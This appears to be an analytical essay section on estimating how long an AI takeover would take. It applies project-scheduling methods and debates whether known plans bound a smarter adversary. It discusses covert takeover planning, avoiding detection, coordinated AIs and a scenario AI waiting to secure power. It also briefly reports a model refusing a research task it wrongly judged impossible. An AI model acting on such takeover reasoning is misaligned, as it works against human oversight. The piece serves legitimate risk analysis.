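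Some plans need more than one of their steps to finish, but not all of them. With four 30-day steps, a plan that needs any two is ready on average at day 28.5, and a plan that needs any three is ready at day 31.5. A takeover by AIs that already run many companies might be like this, because it would need enough of the AIs to act together, but not every one.

### What faster thinking does to the spread

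Faster thinking reduces the average duration of a cognitive step and its standard deviation by the same factor. If a design takes a person an average of 20 days with a standard deviation of 6, an AI ten times as fast takes 2 days with a standard deviation of 0.6. At high speeds, the variation in cognitive steps becomes too small to matter, but the variation in wall-clock steps does not change.

Suppose a wait of 20 days, with a standard deviation of 8, follows the design step. At human speed the two steps take 40 days with a standard deviation of 10 (the square root of 6² + 8²). At ten times human speed they take 22 days with a standard deviation of 8. The total falls by 45% but the standard deviation by only 20%, so the standard deviation rises from 25% of the total to 36%. A forecast of when a fast AI will finish should therefore be less precise, relative to the total time, than a forecast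 for people following the same plan.

A fast planner can also respond to delays as soon as it learns of them. Suppose a delivery has an 80% chance of taking three days and a 20% chance of taking 13, so it averages five. A team that needs a week to notice the delay and choose another supplier reorders on day 10, so the replacement arrives on day 13 at the earliest and saves no time. An AI that reorders on day 3 cuts the average to 3.9 days. Ordering from both suppliers at the start would cut it to 3.4, and a slow planner could do that too.

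### Delays with a common cause

All of these figures assume that delays in different steps are independent. A power cut, a shipping strike or a mistaken belief of the planner's can delay many steps at once. Suppose the durations of the four 30-day steps have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always run late or early together.

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
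| Chance that all four finish by day 30 | 6% | 20% |
| Chance that at least one does | 94% | 80% |
| Average finish if all are needed | Day 35.1 | Day 33.6 |
| Average finish if one is enough | Day 24.9 | Day 26.4 |

Correlation reduces merge bias, but it also makes alternatives less useful. Van Slyke found that merge bias shrank as two paths shared more steps. In his model, the shared steps were the same job. An AI's supposedly separate routes could share something less visible, such as a cloud provider or a theory of how a material behaves.

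When steps run one after another, positive correlation between their durations widens the spread of the total without changing its average. Ten steps with a standard deviation of three days each have a combined standard deviation of 9.5 days if they are independent and 30 days if they are perfectly correlated. PERT assumes independence, so it would make a plan with correlated steps look far more predictable than it is. This matters for a plan that one AI designs from start to finish, because the same misjudgement could affect every step.

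### Attempts that fail

A PERT diagram cannot contain a loop, so it cannot show a team going back to redesign something that failed a test. The Navy's report suggested that engineers might instead estimate how long a step takes if it succeeds and, separately, the chance that it succeeds.

If each attempt at a step takes 30 days and has an independent 50% chance of working, the step takes 60 days on average and has a one-in-eight chance of taking more than 90.

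Failures make the wait at a merge much longer. If a plan needs four such steps and repeats each until it works, the last one succeeds after 3.5 rounds on average, or about 105 days. In the earlier example, ordinary variation added only five days to 30. If the plan needs only one of the four steps to work, the average is 32 days, because at least one nearly always works in the first round. A takeover timeline that includes late deliveries but not failed designs may therefore omit the larger source of delay.

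Repeated attempts can also help an AI, because it may learn from each failure and be more likely to succeed next time. How many attempts it can make depends partly on how likely each one is to be detected.

### Simulated schedules

For plans with many branches, analysts usually use simulation instead of formulas. A program draws a random duration for each step from its range, finds the longest path and records the finish time, then repeats this thousands of times. Van Slyke used 10,000 runs per network in 1963, and estimated that simulating a plan with 200 steps would take an IBM 7090 between 5 and 20 minutes.

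Simulation also shows how often each step lies on the longest path. In one of Van Slyke's examples, the step that was critical most often was not on the critical path PERT identified. It led into several parallel paths, each with a modest chance of being the longest. An analyst looking for the bottleneck in a takeover plan could make the same mistake by naming only the step with the longest average duration.

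The results depend on the ranges that people supply. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes a simulation for a hospital complex in Las Vegas. GAO staff started with 22 risks that the project's executive had identified, then interviewed 14 experts and found 11 more. After merging some and dropping others, they put 20 into the simulation. The schedule for the Coast Guard ship with 57 converging steps had 3,920 remaining activities but only one identified risk, and nobody had simulated it.

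Nobody has built self-copying molecular machines, so there is nobody with experience to interview about how long it would take. *Schedule Risk at Early Acquisition* (2024) warns that a realistic schedule is hard to build even for an ordinary government purchase while the requirements and design are unsettled, and takeover plans are much less settled. Simulating a takeover plan would still help find which guesses affect the finish date most, but the average finish date it produced would be no better than the guesses used.

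### Overruns in human projects

Planners can also use records of finished projects to correct a timeline. Most of the transport projects in Flyvbjerg's data cost more than forecast, so planning errors clearly tend toward underestimates. But these overruns are in money, so they don't show what percentage to add to an AI's schedule. They also don't separate merge bias from other causes, such as optimistic forecasts or poor ground conditions.

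Some of those causes might not affect an AI. The Navy Special Projects Office told its staff not to accept the dates in existing plans and contracts uncritically, because people had set them in haste and under other pressures. It also worried that company commitments would bias its engineers' estimates. An AI planning in secret has no customer to impress or contract to win, so its private forecasts could be more accurate than the published forecasts of human projects. The AI could also learn from more past projects than a human planner has time to study.

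Other differences would make an AI's plan finish later. Many steps in a takeover would be new, whereas transport agencies build roads repeatedly with experienced contractors. When a supplier delivers late, a road builder can complain openly or go to court, but an AI hiding its purpose may have to accept the delay. People who became suspicious would also delay the plan on purpose, probably at the steps where delays hurt it most, and records of ordinary overruns don't cover such delays.

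## Whether timing known plans can bound a smarter adversary

Every duration so far has come from a plan that people thought of. Suppose they devise a plan that would work and takes 200 days. A smarter AI with the same resources and facing the same opposition needs at most 200 days, because it could follow their plan. It may need far fewer, because the quickest plan may be one that nobody has thought of.

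### Upper and lower limits

One workable plan is enough to set an upper limit on the time a takeover needs, but a lower limit has to hold for every plan that would work, including those nobody has found. Computer scientists face the same difficulty with programs. They can show that a computer can solve a problem within an hour by finding one program that does it, but to show that the computer can't do it any faster, they have to rule out every possible program, which is usually much harder.

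| What an analyst shows | What follows for a smarter AI |
| --- | --- |
| A plan works and takes 200 days | It needs at most 200 days |
| A plan has a 30% chance of working within 200 days | It has at least a 30% chance of succeeding within 200 days |
| A plan would fail | Nothing about other plans |
| Every known plan takes at least 200 days | Nothing about unknown plans |
| Every possible plan contains a 200-day step | It needs at least 200 days |

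Timing a known plan puts an upper limit on the time an AI needs, but the AI may choose to take longer. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* waits for years to make its position safer. The limit also depends on the plan working, so Yudkowsky's 2008 plan supports a limit of one week only if its critics are wrong about the chemistry.

Timing known takeover plans can give people a reason to worry, but it can't by itself show that people are safe. Even if every published scenario takes more than a year, there could be a quicker plan, although that possibility doesn't show that one exists.

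### What a minimum time would require

A true minimum time has to come from a step that every successful plan includes and that no planner can shorten, because physics or people fix its duration. The step helps defenders only if it also falls within the exposed interval.

The speed of light is the firmest limit available, but the minimum time it guarantees is far too short to be useful. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, halfway round the Earth, so a question and its answer take at least 0.13 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 such exchanges in a row would take only 22 minutes, and the AI could avoid most of them by running a copy of itself at the other end.

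Biological growth is slower. The fastest microalgae double every couple of hours in good conditions, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of studies by the physicist Damon Binder. At that rate a thousandfold increase takes about 20 hours. But a planner can avoid that wait by starting with a thousand times as much material or by using a plan that involves no living things.

An AI's need to keep its own hardware running looks more promising, because replacing the people who run power stations and chip factories could take years. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an automated economy using current production methods would take about 1.1 years to double. If robots could do an eighth of the necessary work at the start, it would take three doublings, or 3.3 years, before they could do all of it. If they could do half at the start, it would take 1.1 years.

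That wait applies only to plans that remove people, since an AI could take charge of an economy that still relies on human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage in which AIs direct human labourers, before robot factories replace them.

### A minimum that people designed

People can also try to create a step that nobody can hurry. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest set a puzzle that he intended to take 35 years. The solver had to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a published 616-digit number, and repeat this about 80 trillion times. Each squaring needed the result of the one before, so extra computers did not help. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest 2019) compares this to pregnancy, since two women cannot have a baby in four and a half months.

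Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved it in April 2019, 15 years early, after three years and three months of computing on an ordinary desktop processor. A second team finished the following month, after two months of computing on specialised hardware. That works out at about 1.3 microseconds per squaring for Fabrot and 0.07 for the second team. In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest says the 80 trillion squarings remained "unbroken", but the time needed for each one had fallen much more than he predicted.

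Rivest was right about the number of steps but not how long they would take. Even that number wasn't a minimum for everyone, because anyone who knew the two prime numbers behind the puzzle could skip almost all the squarings. That is how Rivest could set the puzzle without doing 35 years of computing himself. A thief who stole the primes could have used the same shortcut.

An earlier estimate of his failed in a different way. In 1977 he calculated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years with the best method and fastest computers of the time. By 1994 volunteers had factored a 129-digit number in about six months, using a better method and about 1,600 machines. He had estimated how long a known plan would take, and the volunteers used a different one.

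### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

MIRI doubts that people could list the steps every takeover plan must contain, and calls predicting the details "a relatively doomed venture". It expects a superintelligence to search far more options than people can and to build one scientific advance on another until people no longer understand the results. It also expects the AI to prefer plans that people haven't foreseen, because those are harder to defend against. MIRI thinks people can show that certain kinds of takeover are possible and set "rough lower bounds" on what the AI could do. Like Yudkowsky's "lower-bound model", these would give upper limits on the time the AI would need for a takeover.

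Yudkowsky uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for being unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident of the result. He named it after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found he couldn't write a convincing story about a mind much greater than his own. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't predict every move, but they still knew it would try to win.

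To show that this is more than ignorance, Yudkowsky imagines a second player called RandomBlue. Before each turn, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about each player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win far more often. This is because a move that surprises the observer probably has a strength the observer missed if Deep Blue chose it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue did.

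An observer can expect a win without knowing how many moves it will take. Another of Yudkowsky's examples, in *Belief in Intelligence*, is more useful for timing. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident that they will arrive.

With two more facts, the visitor could also put limits on the journey time. If the visitor knows one route that takes 40 minutes, a friend who knows the city better should need no more than that. If the airport is 20 kilometres away in a straight line and the car can't exceed 100 kilometres an hour, the drive must take at least 12 minutes, whichever route the friend chooses. Similarly, an analyst can set a minimum time for a takeover without knowing the plan, provided that the minimum doesn't depend on the plan.

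A smarter adversary might have a faster plan that isn't among the known ones. *rich domain*, a short entry by Yudkowsky, defines a rich domain partly as one where the known rules don't let people easily prove that something can't happen. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, because anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw, even against a perfect player. Chess also has some firm limits. For example, no player can deliver checkmate before the second move. But Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that a person playing in the real world could also bribe the opponent or switch the pieces. A bribed opponent could resign before the first move, so the limit on checkmate doesn't limit how soon a player can win.

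An unfamiliar plan can be hard to recognise even when people see it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century, who would lack the facts needed to see why it would cool a house. That person would probably judge poorly which steps were necessary. But an air conditioner still needs energy to move heat and somewhere to put it. Physical limits like these also apply to inventions nobody has imagined, so physics is a better source of minimum times than a list of known methods.

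MIRI goes beyond these points when it expects a takeover to need human help only briefly. Today's engineering falls short of its physical limits, so a faster plan may be possible, but that doesn't show how much of the gap an AI could close in its first month or year. The chess comparison also relies on a fair starting position and a record of past wins. A player with only a king can't checkmate anyone, and no AI has a record of takeovers that would show how much it needs at the start.

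### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI agrees that there is some truth in the comparison with chess, but argues that people can still learn a lot by studying a weaker system than the one they are worried about. Suppose a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at almost every cognitive task, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years. A billion much smarter AIs surely could too, even if nobody knows how to model them.

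One technology it suggests studying is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward. Analysts could assume, for example, that each AI can replace any remote worker and needs one Nvidia H100 chip to run, and then vary those assumptions. The estimate might be very different if the same large number of AIs worked a hundred times faster than humans instead of at human speed. Trying several speeds would show how much of the estimated time comes from thinking.

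If the billion expert-level AIs could build nanotechnology within five years, smarter ones could too, but if they couldn't, much smarter ones might still manage it. Epoch AI claims less for a negative result than for a positive one, saying that it would help people find out what they disagree about. Its proposal is therefore better at setting upper limits on time than lower ones, and MIRI could accept every result without changing its mind about unknown plans.

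Epoch AI's historical examples fit the same pattern. It cites Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets and Arthur C. Clarke's proposal, about 19 years early, that three satellites fixed above the equator could relay signals around almost the whole world. Both men were right about what was possible. Tsiolkovsky also found that solid fuels like gunpowder would be too weak to reach space. He was right about gunpowder, but his result did not hold for all solid fuels. In 1961 the American Scout rocket put a satellite into orbit using better solid fuels and several stages.

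Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples, but adds that showing a plausible route to a technology is easier than predicting when the technology will arrive. That is a fair defence of studies of what is possible, but it weakens the examples as evidence about timing. Epoch AI's procedure ends with a time estimate, and neither example tests how accurate such an estimate would be.

### Binder's solar panels

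Binder's work on energy, the example Epoch AI names, shows how much an estimate can move when the analyst changes the design. It starts from energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. An economy that runs on that system can't grow faster than the system can replace itself, so

growth rate ≤ 1 / payback time

The doubling time is therefore at least 0.69 times the payback time. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days, and a fleet of such panels needs at least 6.9 days to double.

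Today's large solar farms are much slower, with a payback time of about 1.6 years in an economy that ran entirely on their electricity. *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces them with a thin plastic film that rolls out over the ground and lasts one year instead of 25. The figures below for this design include batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission.

| System | Payback time | Shortest doubling time |
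| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's solar farms | 1.6 years | 13 months |
| Thin panels, counting only the energy to make the power system | 10.4 days | 7 days |
| Thin panels, counting factories and production delays too | Not comparable | 16 days |
| Thin panels, with materials at the thermodynamic minimum | 3.4 days | 2.4 days |

The 13 months was a limit on panels built to last for decades, not a physical limit. Dropping that requirement and making everything as light as possible cut the doubling time to 16 days, about 25 times less. Refining copper and nickel still takes about a week, but the parts made from them account for only about 4% of the energy, so this hardly slows growth. A field of panels finished at sunset also produces nothing until sunrise. Binder finds that even a 12-day delay at every link in the supply chain would leave the shortest doubling time between about ten days and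 a month.

These figures assume plenty of robot labour and decades of engineering advances, so they leave out the time needed to develop the technology. Binder's battery design also relies on a catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. Energy is only part of an economy, and robots and computer chips need longer supply chains. Binder thinks these could plausibly slow growth more than energy does, but finds them harder to analyse. According to a comment posted with Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview of Binder, Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

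The study doesn't set a minimum time for a takeover either. The thermodynamic limits apply to any planner who uses the same materials in the same amounts, but a smarter planner might find a design that needs less material. Binder sets aside molecular manufacturing for most of the analysis and says he can't rule out doubling times of several days if tiny machines could do everything locally. A takeover plan might also need no growth in energy supply.

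### Can anyone test an appeal to unknown plans?

If people answer every proposed minimum time by saying that a smarter AI would find another way, no discovery could count against a fast takeover. *The Futility of Intelligence* similarly complains that people can use the word "intelligence", like "magic", to explain anything. Sceptics can make the same mistake by answering every proposed plan with "there will be some bottleneck nobody has thought of", which no evidence could refute either.

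Yudkowsky answers in *Belief in Intelligence* that someone who believes one player is better can make a testable prediction about the result. Someone who thinks Garry Kasparov is the stronger player expects him to win, and a loss would count against that belief. This works well for chess, where people can watch hundreds of games. Nobody can safely test takeovers this way, so tests have to use other tasks in which a better thinker might find a quicker method.

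Defenders in computer security routinely assume that their systems contain flaws they don't know about, with good reason, since people keep finding such flaws. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a new attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. Experts had studied HAWK for more than two years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. The AI found the attack in about 60 hours, supervised by a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography.

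For a small test version of HAWK, the estimated work needed to recover a key fell by a factor of 67 million, from 2^64 to 2^38 operations. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) puts the attack's expected time at three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The attack skips work previously thought necessary, much as an unknown takeover plan might skip a step in the known plans.

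The full-size versions survived. For one of them, the estimate fell from 2^150 basic logic operations to 2^108, which cuts the work by a factor of about four trillion. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would still need about ten million years. Cryptographers can build in such large margins because a slightly longer key adds little work for its users and can multiply an attacker's work enormously. By contrast, a rule that makes everyone wait 60 days for a delivery instead of 30 delays an attacker by at most a month, and it delays honest buyers by a month too.

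Researchers can also count how often a search for unknown attacks succeeds. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents look for weaknesses in published cryptographic designs and then checked the results. Eight designs failed at their stated settings or claims, and three others yielded no attack. These eleven designs may not be typical, so eight out of eleven isn't a general failure rate. But counts like this let researchers test how far the claim "there may be an attack nobody knows" is true.

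Security engineers also limit what they assume an intruder can do. They might assume that an intruder can get into any one machine by an unknown route, but not into a machine with no power. They then look for defences that work whatever the route, such as cutting off the network, as Hugging Face did in July. The equivalent for takeover plans would be to look for things that many different plans need, such as large numbers of working chips, and keep those under human control. This could stop plans that nobody has thought of, but not a plan that doesn't need those things or that persuades the people in charge of them.

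### Evidence that should change people's minds

The length of known plans should reassure people less each time a stronger system beats the experts' best method by skipping a step they thought necessary. The HAWK attack is one such case, but it needed only mathematics and computers, so cases from physical work would be more relevant. If experts agreed that a laboratory project needed at least ten rounds of tests and an AI finished it in three with the same equipment, their estimates for other projects would deserve less trust.

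People who expect unknown plans to be very fast should become less confident if better planners stop finding large savings. For example, if four successive models, each clearly smarter than the last, needed ten, six, five and five rounds for the same project, that would suggest a minimum of about five rounds with that equipment. Confidence should also fall if engineers studied several very different ways of making power, chips and robots and found that all of them took months to double. For energy, Binder's result is evidence in favor of fast unknown plans, because one design change cut the time so much.

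A model's own opinion about what is possible is weaker evidence. Claude Mythos Preview at first refused to look for a better attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard, because it considered further improvement impossible. After a researcher encouraged it to try new ideas, it found an attack that was still impractical but, according to The Decoder, 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier ones.

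Repeated failures to find a faster plan also have limited value. If a strong planner tried to beat the experts' best time on 30 independent projects and failed every time, its chance of success on a similar project could still be almost 10%, since a planner with a 10% chance each time would fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time. After 300 failures, its chance could still be about 1%. A smarter planner than the one tested could have a higher chance of success.
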